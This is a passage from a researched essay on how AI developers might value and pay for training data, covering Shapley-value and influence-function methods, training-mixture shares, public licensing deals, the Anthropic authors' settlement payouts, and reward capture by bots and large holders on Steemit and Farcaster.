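Sampling introduces errors large enough to affect payment. In the example of A, B and C, A adds either 60 points or nothing, depending on whether she joins before B. After 64 random orders, her estimated value will typically be off by about four points, and B loses any points A gains by luck. The two could easily be paid $3,400 and $2,600 for identical data. Sampling more orders would narrow the gap, but halving the typical error takes four times as many.

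There are shortcuts for smaller models. *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024) uses the fact that an item's contribution shrinks at a predictable rate as the dataset grows. Its estimates converged to the same values as ordinary sampling on four datasets, including film reviews, but the model was logistic regression, a simple method for sorting things into categories. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) trains a separate model to predict Shapley values, which can then produce them immediately for new test questions. The techniques that reduce the computation needed to train this model also lose some accuracy.

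### Influence functions and large language models

Each training example slightly changes a model's internal numbers. Influence functions use the finished model to estimate how its error on a particular question would have changed if one example had been missing. This requires no retraining, so the method can score millions of training examples for one question.

Researchers at Anthropic applied influence functions to large language models in 2023. Vincent and Hecht see this work as a sign that the method may be viable for web-scale data. The researchers found that a small number of training passages accounted for much of the total influence, but concluded that the outputs they examined came from the combined effect of many passages and couldn't be attributed to one or a handful.

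This is useful to an engineer who wants to know why a model gave a strange answer, but a payment scheme needs much more. Each score concerns one question, so the payer would have to choose which questions count and combine their scores. A method that traces a blogger's influence through pretraining also has to trace it through post-training and into any later models trained on this model's output.

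Assessments from 2025 and 2026 are mostly sceptical that one person's contribution can be measured. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) argues that developers should pay for data, but concedes that valuing every item in a large training set is generally intractable and leaves scalable methods to future research. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) suggests that it often makes more sense to price a whole collection, or access to it, than a single work.

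Measurement is easier when there are few contributors. A chatbot that searches the web may use ten pages to answer a question. Testing the effect of dropping a page requires only another answer, not another training run, so all 1,024 combinations of pages can be tested, at least for a sample of questions. This is probably why there is a working example of payment by measured contribution for live retrieval before there is one for pretraining. Parallel, a start-up building a search engine for AI agents, recently launched Index, a service that pays publishers and independent creators when agents use their work. According to *Compensation Design* (2026), Index sets the payments by estimating each source's Shapley value.

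Commissioned data is also easier to test, because the developer can train with and without a batch of 1,000 checklists written by lawyers before ordering more. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* proposes using such valuations to set annotators' pay. The batch still has to be large enough to show an effect, so the test works better for comparing suppliers than individual lawyers.

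### How design choices change the answer

A method that is practical to compute can still produce results that depend on arbitrary decisions. Vincent and Hecht demonstrated this most clearly in 2023. They generated artificial data points, each described by five numbers and belonging to one of two groups, and trained logistic regression to tell the groups apart. Each point stood for one person's contribution. Most experiments used 5,000 points, valued in batches of 200 to keep the computation manageable.

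One study valued each person's data with Beta Shapley, a variant of the Shapley value that lets the designer choose which dataset sizes count most. One setting mainly measures how much a person's data helps a model that has only about 25 other points to learn from, and another mainly measures how much it helps a model that already has about 175. Under the first setting, the most valuable person scored 7.34, meaning that her data raised the model's accuracy by about seven percentage points on average. Under the second, the top score was 0.7.

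Even if the payer were dividing a fixed sum, the tenfold gap would matter, because the scores didn't all shrink equally. With the emphasis on large datasets, more scores were close to zero and more were negative, meaning that the data had made the model worse. If people with negative scores get nothing, the same pot goes to fewer people. Vincent and Hecht suggest that anyone who insists on individual valuation should emphasise small datasets, which could help avoid very concentrated payments. But real AI models learn from enormous datasets, so the fairer-looking scores don't match the developer's situation.

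The number of groups the data was sorted into also affected the scores. Using sixteen groups instead of two cut the top score from 7.34 to 2.90 with the emphasis on small datasets, but spread the scores out with the emphasis on large ones. The size of the test set hardly mattered. When Vincent and Hecht turned scores into hypothetical payments averaging $2,000 per American household, design choices greatly changed how much the payments varied and how far they favoured richer households.

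The simulation was simple, so its exact figures are weak evidence about a language model. It also assumed that everyone made one contribution of the same size. On a real forum, a few people write thousands of posts and most write one or two, and Vincent and Hecht expect these differences in number to matter more than differences in the value of individual posts. Real payments would therefore probably be less equal than the simulated ones.

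An earlier study, *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2019), used well-known datasets and algorithms instead of artificial data. It found that seemingly harmless choices could severely concentrate dividends and produce differences between demographic groups. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) similarly found that minor technical choices changed both leave-one-out and Shapley scores too much for them to set fair pay. It recommends that buyers fix prices in advance, independently of any particular algorithm. This would also help sellers, who otherwise have to hand over their data before learning what it is worth.

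The choice of test is political because it affects who gets paid. If the payer tests a model mainly on English legal questions, the money will go to English-speaking lawyers. It would go to different people if the test covered medical advice in Swahili. Vincent and Hecht suggest using this deliberately, by building tests that emphasise groups AI systems serve badly. A government might do that, but a company would more likely test what its customers pay for.

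### Valuing groups instead of individuals

Vincent and Hecht also tried grouping people's data into coalitions, so that the developer gets all of a group's data or none of it. With two coalitions, an exact Shapley calculation takes four training runs. If everyone in California joined one of ten coalitions, the state could calculate exact Shapley values with 1,024 runs or leave-one-out values with about ten. A large developer could do about ten runs even with fairly big models.

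Dividing the simulated data among more and smaller coalitions lowered each coalition's score and turned more scores negative. This is another example of diminishing returns, and it gives people another reason to have their contributions valued together, as a data union could arrange.

When contributors are paid in groups, each coalition has to divide its own payment. It can share the money equally, pay by hours worked or run its own valuation on a smaller scale. Vincent and Hecht count this as an advantage because the members decide instead of an outside statistician. A group of photographers may well agree on a rule they find fair, but the rule will reflect their judgment, not a measurement of how much each photograph contributed to the model.

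### Sharing a royalty on each output

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the Shapley value to divide the income from each thing a model produces, rather than valuing data by the model's test scores. Suppose four artists license their paintings to an image generator. The developer trains sixteen versions of the model, one for each combination of artists, including none. When a customer buys a picture, the developer calculates how likely each version would have been to generate it. An artist whose work makes the picture more likely across many combinations gets a large share of the royalty, and an artist whose work never affects the likelihood gets nothing.

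With shares of 30, 30 and 20, as in the earlier example, a 40-cent royalty would give A and B 15 cents each and C 10 cents. The developer trains the sixteen versions once and can reuse them for every later sale. Payment depends on what customers buy, just as ASCAP's payments depend on which songs are played, so nobody has to invent a general test of quality.

The arrangement suits a few owners with large, distinctive collections. With twenty owners, it would need more than a million versions of the model unless the developer used sampling. It also has the same weakness to copying, since an account that registers another artist's paintings would share her royalties. It may not distinguish much between contributors when the picture is ordinary, because almost any photographer's work could help a model draw a cat on a sofa.

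*What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to generated music, with payments that depend on an estimate of how much each creator's recordings contributed to the model's outputs. *AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) also gives credit to the people who built the base model, adjusted it and wrote the prompt. The calculation is manageable because each stage usually has ten participants or fewer.

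Shi and colleagues measure an image's contribution by how similar it is to the final picture. They found that even images with almost no connection to the picture got positive scores, so they added a penalty for weak contributors and tuned it to match human judgments. That is a sensible fix, but it builds people's opinions about who deserves credit into the formula.

### Using the training mixture

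In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, Weyl and Castro Fernandez agree with developers that the valuation techniques researchers have proposed are impractical, but argue that nobody needs a price for each item, because developers produce the information for a workable estimate every time they train a model.

Weyl and Castro Fernandez think a developer's training mixture, the proportions in which it blends news, code, books, forum posts and other text, shows how valuable each source is relative to the others. If a developer gives quality journalism more weight than social media comments, it must have found journalism more useful. They would estimate how much of the model's total value comes from data by combining economic theory with scaling laws, the formulas that developers fit to predict how a model will improve with more data and computing power.

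In textbook economics, if a market is competitive and doubling every input doubles the output, an input's share of the value is the percentage rise in output divided by the percentage rise in that input alone. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion and 1% more data would raise its value by 0.2%. Data's share is then 20%, or $2 billion. If news makes up 5% of the training data and data's share is divided in proportion to each source's size, news publishers together get $100 million.

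The approach takes little extra work because developers run most of the necessary experiments anyway. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Engineers train a small model many times on different mixtures of data, fit a formula to the results, and use it to find the best blend. Each source needs only one value, so adding another million bloggers to the "web pages" category requires no extra work.

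The share of each kind of text in a training mixture doesn't show what a page of that kind is worth. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of training to do and plenty of every kind of text. It will add news until one more page of news helps no more than one more page of anything else. At the best blend, the last page added of every kind is worth the same, whether that kind makes up 5% of the mixture or 50%. The percentages show how much of each kind the developer wanted, and they are a reasonable basis for dividing a pool of money among sources.

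Scarce text complicates the division further. Apple's *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* found that developers can usefully repeat a scarce source 15 to 20 times in one mixture. A billion words of medical text used 15 times would fill as much of the mixture as 15 billion words of ordinary web pages used once. If developers paid by share of the mixture, the medical writers would earn 15 times as much per word. They should probably earn more, since their writing is hard to replace, but 15 times is likely too much because each repetition helps less than the last.

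The best mixture also depends on what the developer is trying to build. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) defines it by the kinds of text the developer wants the model to handle well and the size of the computing budget. A company that builds a coding assistant will use more code and pay novelists less, even though the novels haven't changed. Mixtures are therefore not a neutral measure of what people contributed, though they could still be used as prices, since buyers normally decide what a thing is worth to them.

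Different kinds of text also make each other more useful for training. Hamidieh (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, estimates these effects and predicts a model's performance better than formulas that ignore where the data came from. Suppose that code alone is worth 30 points, mathematics alone is worth 30, and the two together are worth 80. Neither source produces the extra 20 points by itself. A Shapley calculation would split them equally, giving each source 40, and would be practical to compute with only ten or so kinds of text.

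Data's overall share is even less certain. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) points out that standard scaling laws measure only the quantity of data and assume that all of it is equally good, so a page of spam counts as much as a page of a textbook. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list estimating data's contribution to production among the field's open problems. The textbook rule also assumes competition, whereas advocates of paying for data usually complain that there is too little competition.

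Researchers also disagree about whether small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. Apple's *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* reports that a few small training runs predicted the performance of larger models and new data mixtures. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, say that existing formulas extrapolate poorly to large models, and propose one in which a mixture's effect varies with the model's size. If they are right, payment shares calculated from a small model could be wrong for the large model that earns the revenue.

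These problems make the method approximate, but a rough division among ten kinds of text is still far easier to achieve than a price for each of ten billion documents. The method can't determine what one journalist is owed, because it only estimates a share for news as a whole, and somebody else has to divide that money between an investigative reporter and a horoscope writer. It also relies on the developer's honesty. A company whose bill depended on its training mixture could label licensed articles as ordinary web pages or have an older model rewrite them, a trick that Vincent's proposed tax is meant to prevent.

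### Experiments that could settle it

Developers keep their data mixtures secret, so outsiders can't check any of these estimates for a commercial model. A developer could make checking possible by publishing the proportions it used, the results of its small experiments with other proportions, and a test of the conclusions at full size. Hamidieh's check is a good example of the last step. It involved training models on the mixtures that the formula predicted would be best and worst, to see whether they ranked in that order.

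Researchers could calculate the value of each kind of text using several reasonable methods. If all of them put news at 4% to 6% of the data's total value, publishers and developers would have a basis for bargaining. If the estimates ranged from 1% to 10%, the choice of method would determine who gained, and a negotiated price or an equal split would be easier to defend.

To test whether individual contributions can be valued, a developer could train a medium-sized language model on the work of, say, 10,000 identified writers and score each writer with influence functions. It could then retrain the model without the 100 highest scorers, compare the result with removing 100 writers at random, and repeat everything several times to allow for chance. Registering a few writers twice would show whether copies raise their owners' payments. If removing the high scorers hurt the model's performance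 no more than removing random writers, nobody should use the scores to pay people. If it hurt performance far more every time, the scores would be good enough to identify valuable groups, although a single writer's effect might still be too small to distinguish from random variation.

On his blog Data Leverage, Vincent recommends calculating and openly discussing data values for economic sectors, groups of firms, individual firms and perhaps interest groups, but probably not for individual people or books. For example, DPCMO could use a figure for all Danish newspapers in its dispute with OpenAI, without anyone having to work out what each reporter's articles were worth.

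## Who receives the money?

If OpenAI and Denmark's publishers agreed on what all Danish journalism was worth as training data, OpenAI would pay the publishers. A reporter's share would depend on her contract with her publisher, and she might get nothing. Most contributors to AI training have no contract beyond the terms they accepted when they opened an account.

### The sums in 73 public deals

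Jia and colleagues tried to trace payments through the 73 public deals they listed and found a sum for only 16. Fifteen of those sums total $677.3 million, payable to aggregators. The sixteenth is the $2,500 that a HarperCollins author receives for a book. Six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with whoever supplied the material, and of those six, only the HarperCollins deal has a public figure. Jia and colleagues conclude that documented payments to creators round to zero.

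The $677.3 million total combines payments over different periods, including one year of Google's payments to Reddit and five years of OpenAI's payments to News Corp. The News Corp payments make up more than a third of the total. Where sources gave a range, Jia and colleagues used the lowest figure.

The count of six is also rough. Two of the deals, with the AI search companies Perplexity and ProRata, share revenue with publishers, so only four pay individuals. But the six don't include Le Monde, which gives its journalists a quarter of its licensing revenue, or Shutterstock, which pays photographers from a special fund. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their list leans towards large, English-language and American deals.

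People who receive none of the money also differ in what they already got for their writing. News Corp's staff reporters were paid a salary for their articles, and in the United States an employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write. Reddit's users got to use the site.

OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was more than $3.5 billion. Most of the $677.3 million, which equals 19% of that revenue, came from other buyers or covers several years. The three OpenAI deals on the list that have a price come to about $95 million, counting one year of News Corp's contract and the minimum for Axel Springer and Shutterstock. That is less than 3% of OpenAI's 2024 revenue, but the true share was higher because OpenAI appears in 21 other entries without a price. The list ends in 2025, and OpenAI's revenue has grown a lot since then. Meta agreed to pay more than three times the $677.3 million to settle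 two privacy cases, one with Texas over biometric data and the other over Cambridge Analytica.

Even the public prices are uncertain. Open Data Labs' *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)* lists Yelp's deal with Perplexity at $47 million, while Jia and colleagues give $25 million. It lists Axel Springer's deal with OpenAI at $1 million to $5 million, while they give at least $20 million. The Open Data Labs list contains obvious errors, such as the same "$450M ARR" (annual recurring revenue) for two unrelated deals, so its figures are probably less reliable, but outsiders can't check either list against the contracts.

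### From the platform to the person

Reddit's data contracts were worth $203 million in early 2024, and according to Jia and colleagues the volunteers who wrote the posts received none of it. Sharing the money would not have made many of them much better off. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year. If 10 million people wrote the posts and Reddit split half the fee equally among them, each would get $3 a year. But posting is very uneven. If 1% of those people wrote half of the material and Reddit paid by quantity, they would each get $150 a year and everyone else about $1.50. With 100 million writers, each of these payments would be a tenth as large.

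A HarperCollins author receives far more than a Reddit user. Open Data Labs puts the price at $5,000 per title for three years, so the author's half comes to about $830 a year. The main reason for the difference is probably that Reddit's terms of service already let it license what its users post, whereas HarperCollins's authors had to opt in, so the publisher needed to offer them something.

Authors may not get an equal share even when a publisher needs their consent. Bloomsbury has invited its authors to opt in to possible future licences in return for a 20% royalty, according to the same list. On a title licensed for $5,000, the author would receive $1,000.

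Shutterstock licenses its library to AI developers and, through its Contributor Fund, pays contributors a percentage of the revenue in proportion to how much each has supplied (Chaimanowong, 2026, *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*). Jia and colleagues list four Shutterstock deals from 2024, with Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI, worth at least $25 million each, but they list no payments to photographers. As a hypothetical example, if Shutterstock passed on 20% of $100 million and its library held 500 million items, each item would earn four cents, and a photographer with 1,000 pictures would get $40.

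### The Anthropic settlement, book by book

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books provides the clearest public record of payouts. Because a court supervised it, anyone can trace the payments from the company to the author.

The lawyers and administrators are paid first. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists deductions of about $101.6 million for the authors' lawyers and $20.9 million for expenses, administration and awards to the three authors who brought the case. That leaves $1,377.5 million for 440,490 claimed books, or $3,127 per book.

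Under the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), every book earns the same amount regardless of length or sales, so nobody had to measure how much each book contributed to a model. If a publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher split the payment equally by default, and the author receives about $1,560. Authors who self-published or regained their rights from the publisher keep the full payment.

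Splitting each book's payment equally between author and publisher still gives very unequal totals. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles in the settlement, and Writer Beware calculates that its half will come to about $21 million. Most authors have only a few books to claim for. Many think they were the ones harmed and shouldn't have to share the money. One wrote that a publisher had failed to register the copyright in three of their books, which excluded those books from the settlement, but would still take half the payment for two others.

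Publishers have a reasonable case too. One reader of Writer Beware pointed out that half is much more than an author's usual royalty. More than 170 publishers also gave the settlement's administrator contact details for finding rights holders, and an author who never filed a claim may still receive her share if a publisher's claim names her.

Textbook authors have a harder time because the default split doesn't apply to educational works, so their share depends on their contracts. An author whose contract gave her 15%, for example, would get about $470 instead of $1,560. Albanese (2026), in *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process*, reports that the head of the Textbook & Academic Authors Association (TAA) asked the court to recognise the "inherent burden on authors" who have to dispute these percentages with better-resourced publishers. Pressure may have helped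 persuade Macmillan to move to an equal split, a change described in TAA's *Macmillan Adjusts Anthropic Settlement Allocation to 50 Percent for Educational Works*.

Most authors whose books Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries will get nothing from the settlement. According to Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement*, the libraries held about seven million works, but fewer than 500,000 qualified, largely because the settlement covers only books whose copyrights were registered in time.

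The first payments from the Anthropic copyright settlement, about 70% of each award, were scheduled for the week of 23 November 2026, according to the settlement website. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* on 28 November that writers had begun to receive them. The first payment is $2,203.56 a book, or about $1,100 for an author who receives half. Anthropic's stock-market listing made its last $450 million due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

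The cost of finding and paying people matters more when each payment is small. The court put the administrator's expenses at about $15 million, or $34 for each claimed book. That is about 1% of a $3,127 award but more than ten times the $3 a year in the Reddit example. Reddit could pay its users for less because they already have accounts, but it would still need their bank and tax details.

### When payment costs creators their sales

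Shutterstock and Adobe Stock sell photographers' pictures and also offer AI image generators trained on those pictures. The European Parliament, among others, wants creators to be paid for such training and to be able to refuse it. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of a site like these in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, and found that payment could make photographers better off while leaving some of them with no sales.

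The model has two photographers, one better than the other, whose styles are at opposite ends of a range of tastes. Customers' tastes are spread evenly along the range, and each customer buys at most one picture. A photographer's picture is worth less to customers whose tastes are further from her style, but an AI picture fits everyone's taste exactly. The site sets one price for both photographers' pictures and another for AI pictures. Each photographer gets a fixed share of her own sales and leaves if she can't cover the cost of staying on the site. Her pictures are then removed from the training data too.

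The site wants to keep both photographers because its AI gets worse if it loses either one's work. In the model, an AI trained on only one photographer's pictures can't sell alongside them, and nobody would pay for an AI trained without pictures from either photographer.

If the site pays no compensation, photographers have to allow training to use the site, and the site keeps all the income from AI pictures. The weaker photographer then earns money only from her sales, so to stop her leaving, the site has to keep the price of photographers' pictures low enough that some customers still choose hers over AI pictures.

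With compensation, photographers can refuse to have their pictures used for AI training, and those who agree split a share of the AI income equally. The weaker photographer's half easily covers her costs, so the site no longer needs to sell her pictures to keep her. The site raises the price of photographers' pictures, more customers turn to AI, and she stays only as a supplier of training data.

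The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its examples, scaled to 1,000 customers. A customer whose taste a picture fits exactly values it at $7 if the better photographer took it and $4 if the weaker one did. An AI picture is worth $5.50 to every customer. The photographers' share is 30%.

| | Without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a photographer's picture | $3.51 | $6.25 |
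| Price of an AI picture | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Weaker photographer's sales | 49 | 0 |
| Better photographer's sales | 349 | 75 |
| AI pictures sold | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker photographer's income after costs | $0 | $712 |
| Better photographer's income after costs | $277 | $814 |
| Site's profit | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Customers' gain (value minus price) | $621 | $28 |
| Total gain | $5,187 | $5,443 |

The weaker photographer's costs are about $52. Without compensation, the site sets the price so that her 30% of the revenue from 49 sales exactly covers them. With compensation, she sells none of her own pictures, because nobody will pay $6.25 for a picture worth at most $4, but she gets 15% of $5,088 in AI sales, or $763.

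Customers lose almost all of their earlier gains. They used to buy photographers' pictures for less than the pictures were worth to them, but an AI picture's price equals its worth to them, so they gain nothing by buying one. The total gain still rises because more people get a picture that fits their taste.

The site makes $400 less, so in this example it would pay only if the law required it. If the weaker photographer's costs were above about $85, the site would choose to pay without a legal requirement, because relying on sales to keep her would mean cutting the price too far.

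Compensation affects sales more as the AI improves. The photographers' sales stay the same if they aren't compensated, because the site still needs to keep both of them. With compensation, the better photographer also loses all her sales once the AI matches the quality of her work, though both photographers still earn money from their data.

The result weakens if customers have to work at their prompts to get a good AI picture, a case Luo and colleagues also considered. In the example, the weaker photographer would start selling again only if that effort cost each customer more than about $3.60, or two-thirds of what an AI picture is worth.

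Under equal sharing, the weaker photographer gets $763. If the site instead paid each photographer according to how much her work improved the AI, the weaker one would get $555. That would still cover her costs, but a photographer whose pictures added very little might not earn enough to stay.

The most important assumption is that a photographer who leaves takes her data with her, for example because a licence expires. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a site with permanent rights to her old pictures would have less reason to protect her sales. It could let AI take her customers and pay her nothing.

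Each photographer also matters more in the model than in practice, because the model has only two. On a site with a million, losing one would hardly affect the AI, so the site wouldn't set its prices to keep her, although it might worry about losing photographers as a group. Refusing to pay therefore probably protects creators' sales much less in practice than in the model, so the model is a weak argument against compensation. The model also doesn't describe Reddit's deal with Google, since Google doesn't set the price of anything Reddit's users sell.

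### A model with the opposite result

In Chaimanowong's model, payment leads people to make more work themselves. People post pictures or videos on a platform and earn money when the audience likes them. Each person can make something by hand, which takes time and money, or generate it for free with an AI tool that the platform doesn't control. The AI makes too much of some styles and too little of others, so some niches get few posts. Their fans find less to like, and the platform earns less.

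The platform can't tell which posts people made by hand, but it can see what each post earned, so it pays a fixed bonus for any post that earns more than a threshold. A handmade post for a neglected niche has little competition and is likely to qualify. An AI post is more likely to end up in a crowded style, where posts earn too little to qualify. The bonus makes handmade work worthwhile for more people, and if the platform chooses the threshold well, its extra revenue exceeds what it pays in bonuses.

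Bonuses help less as the AI gets better at serving niches. In one of Chaimanowong's examples, half the audience has tastes that the AI neglects. Without a bonus, some people keep making their own work only if fewer than about one in seven AI posts suits that half. If the share is higher, everyone uses AI unless the bonus is generous. Even a well-designed bonus never gets rid of AI posts completely.

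Platforms pay for different things in the two models. In Luo and colleagues' model, the site pays photographers for pictures it already has, whether or not anyone buys them, and it profits when customers choose AI. In Chaimanowong's model, the platform pays creators the bonus only when a post finds an audience. It sells no AI and loses money when its pages fill up with similar posts. A law that simply required sites to pay creators could therefore reduce or increase the amount of human work people see, depending on what sites had to pay for. Both papers are theoretical, and neither shows how large the effect would be on a real platform.

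### Figures that would settle the question

Licensing deals would be much easier to judge if the companies published the price, the length of the deal, whether it covered training or live access, and how much the seller passed on. A fund like Shutterstock's would also need to publish how many people it paid and the median payment, because an average can mislead. If a fund paid $20 million to a million contributors, the average would be $20. But if 1,000 picture agencies took half of the money, everyone else would get an average of about $10.

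Sellers can publish such figures only if they know whose work they sold. Jia and colleagues want records of where each item came from to stay with the data through every sale and stage of training. Current practice falls well short of this. In an audit they cite, over 70% of more than 1,800 datasets omitted licence information.

Sales records could test Luo and colleagues' model. Shutterstock could publish photographers' prices and sales from before and after the Contributor Fund began, grouped by photographers' past sales, and researchers could compare them with records from a site that trains on pictures without paying. If the model is right, the price of photographers' pictures should rise relative to AI pictures on the site that pays, and the weakest sellers there should lose the largest share of their sales but stay on the site. If their sales fall just as fast on the site that doesn't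 pay for training, AI is taking their customers anyway, and the payments are only extra income.

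## How far are rewards for content captured by bots and large holders?

Shutterstock and Reddit keep their payment records private, but Steemit and Farcaster pay people through public blockchains, so researchers can see who collected the money. Those records show two main ways to take more than a fair share. People with little money can run many accounts or post large amounts of junk, and people with a lot of money can buy voting power and use it. Weighting votes by stake, as Steemit does, removes the advantage of fake accounts, but it gives large holders voting power that they can use on their own posts or rent out.

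### The trade in votes on Steemit

Li and Palanisamy searched the Steem blockchain for people buying votes. They counted a STEEM payment as suspicious if the attached note contained only a link to the sender's own recent post and the recipient then voted for that post within a week of its publication. About 2.9 million of the 18.2 million payments made between March 2016 and August 2018, or 16%, fitted this pattern. The busiest recipient sold 113,068 votes for nearly $1 million, or a little under $9 each.

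The 16% is a share of the number of payments, not of rewards or votes, so it doesn't measure how much of the reward pool went to people who had bought votes. The method also misses sales in which the buyer left out the link or paid in another currency.

Most of the suspected sellers seemed to be bots, with words like "boost", "upvote" or "whale" in their account names. Large holders lent them stake for rent, which made their votes worth buying. One lender earned more than $1.5 million from this. Li and Palanisamy linked that lender to the top-ranked of the 21 elected accounts that run the Steem blockchain, so a leading lender to vote sellers also had influence over how the platform operated.

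Bid bots were the most common vote sellers, according to *Financial Incentives in Crowdsourced Content Curation* (Monteoliva Mosteiro, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh. Authors send the bot money, and it divides one full-strength vote among them in proportion to their bids, without anyone having to read the posts. Suppose the vote is worth $100 from the reward pool, ten authors bid $7 each, and nobody else votes for their posts. Under the rules at the time, the authors shared $75 and the bot kept $25 as the voter. After subtracting their bids, the authors make 50 cents each, or $5 in total, and the bot and the people who lent it stake get the other $95.

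Bots also earned a large part of the money meant for people who found good posts. In July 2018, eight of the ten accounts that earned the most for voting were voting bots.

### What a large holder earned by voting for himself

Holders who didn't want to sell their votes could use them on dummy posts of their own, and their voting strength recovered fast enough for ten full votes a day. Monteoliva Mosteiro calculated from blockchain data for late July 2018 that this would increase a holder's stake by 19% a year. His formula gives that figure if holders keep only the author's three-quarters of each payout. It gives about 26% if they also collect the voter's quarter, so the true return was probably higher than 19%.

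At an annual return of 19%, if the price of STEEM held steady, a user with $12.50 locked up, the minimum Steemit recommended, would have earned about $2.40 a year for casting 3,650 votes. A user with $1 million locked up would have earned $190,000.

Self-voters could hide what they were doing by voting for one another in a ring, or by lending stake to several accounts of their own. One proposal was to reduce the weight of a user's vote each time they voted for the same account. This would make small rings less profitable, but it would also penalise a reader who votes for her favourite author every week, and a ring could avoid the penalty by recruiting more members.

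### Which posts earned money, and who was posting

Most people who wrote for Steemit without buying votes earned nothing. Thelwall downloaded the site's posts in July 2017 and found that 82% of 58,054 first posts in English had earned nothing, as had 78% of 925,092 later posts. The highest-paid first post, about promoting Steemit in South Africa, made $20,681. The highest-paid later post, which announced the first graphical interface for the Steem blockchain, made $44,529.

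New users did best if they introduced themselves warmly. Words such as "my", "name", "love" and "community" were much more common in first posts that earned at least ten cents, while news reports, diet advice and discussions of cryptocurrency prices tended to earn less. Longer posts earned more at first, but for first posts this advantage had almost disappeared by August 2016. Thelwall measured what people rewarded, not the quality of the posts. Friendly introductions may have been what a new community needed, but an AI developer would probably have little reason to pay for thousands of them.

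Other accounts posted automatically. In *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2021) examined 984 Steemit accounts that had each written at least 40 posts or replies between February and December 2019. Two people labelled the accounts by hand, mainly by looking for ten or more consecutive messages that followed the same template, and classified 325 of them, about a third, as bots. The sample included only frequent posters, so that share can't be applied to all users. Some of the bots only left receipts for votes, and the study didn't measure how much the 325 accounts earned.

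In *Impact of Bot Involvement in an Incentivized Blockchain-Based Online Social Media Platform*, Delkhosh, Gopal and colleagues (2023) found that more bot activity on Steemit went with more human activity, although the link weakened as a post collected more votes. They used a statistical model of how changes in bot and human activity relate over time. When Steemit changed its rewards, both bots and people changed their behaviour.

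Steemit's rules may explain the extra human activity. The platform paid voters more if they voted early for a post that later became popular, so a bot's large vote could signal to people that a post was worth backing. Some of the extra activity would then be reward farming, meaning activity done to collect the reward and not for its intended purpose. But bots can also encourage people when no money is involved. On the Chinese social network Weibo, a bot that commented on users' posts led other people to engage more with those posts but didn't lead users to post more overall, according to INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025).

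### How unequal the payments were on Farcaster

Researchers usually measure inequality on these platforms with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person in a large group has everything. Steemit's coefficient is about 0.99, according to a 2024 study of wealth by Barbara Guidi and two co-authors that Yang and colleagues cite. A group of 100 people in which one person owned everything would have the same coefficient.

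Yang and colleagues then studied the 574,829 Farcaster users who had linked a digital wallet by April 2025, or 64% of all users. Tips and rewards had reached 103,666 people, about one in six of those who had ever posted. The table uses the study's figures to compare the three schemes that paid people by nomination or formula.

| Scheme | How people qualified | People paid | Gini | Largest total | First-time recipients |
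|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEGEN | Other users nominated them | 47,748 | 0.84 | $492,133 | 59% in late April 2024, about 16% by June |
| MOXIE | A public formula counted posts, replies and stake | 21,505 | 0.92 | $15,543 | 7.6% on average |
| Farcaster's weekly dollars | A secret formula based on engagement | 28,181 | 0.86 | $1,773 | 48% on average |

Gini coefficients for tips ranged from 0.72 to 0.94, depending on the token. The highest figure, for a token called HIGHER, is less alarming because the bots were giving money away, not collecting it. Two bots sent 92% of the HIGHER tips, mostly in tiny amounts to people who replied to posts or entered lottery draws. Since 80% of recipients got less than five cents in total, the few who got a larger tip from someone else stood out.

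These Gini coefficients are all lower than Steemit's 0.99, but I don't think the comparison supports Yang and colleagues' suggestion that having many schemes side by side reduces the problems of having only one. The Steemit figure describes what people own, while the Farcaster figures describe what people received and leave out everyone who received nothing. DEGEN paid about 5% of Farcaster's 894,678 accounts, and including the other 95% would raise its Gini coefficient from 0.84 to about 0.99. Many of the unpaid accounts were inactive or opened after the scheme ended, but counting only accounts that had ever posted gives nearly the same result.

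Yang and colleagues report that the share of recipients who were new ranged from 7.6% to 70%, but this compares MOXIE's average over about 30 weeks with DEGEN's peak, which was 59% in their weekly data. The share falls as a scheme runs out of people it hasn't yet paid, and by DEGEN's last two months it was only about 16%. The remaining gap is closer to twofold than ninefold, but it still suggests that DEGEN's nominations from other users were more open to newcomers than MOXIE's public formula, which favoured people with stake.

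### Whether the rewards brought better posts

People who receive rewards were usually posting a lot already, so comparing them with everyone else would make any reward look effective. Yang and colleagues instead matched each recipient with a user who hadn't received the reward but had an account of similar age and a similar record of posting, replying, following and liking. They then compared how the two changed over four weeks. If a recipient went from four posts a week to six, and her match went from four to five, the estimated effect of the reward would be one extra post a week.

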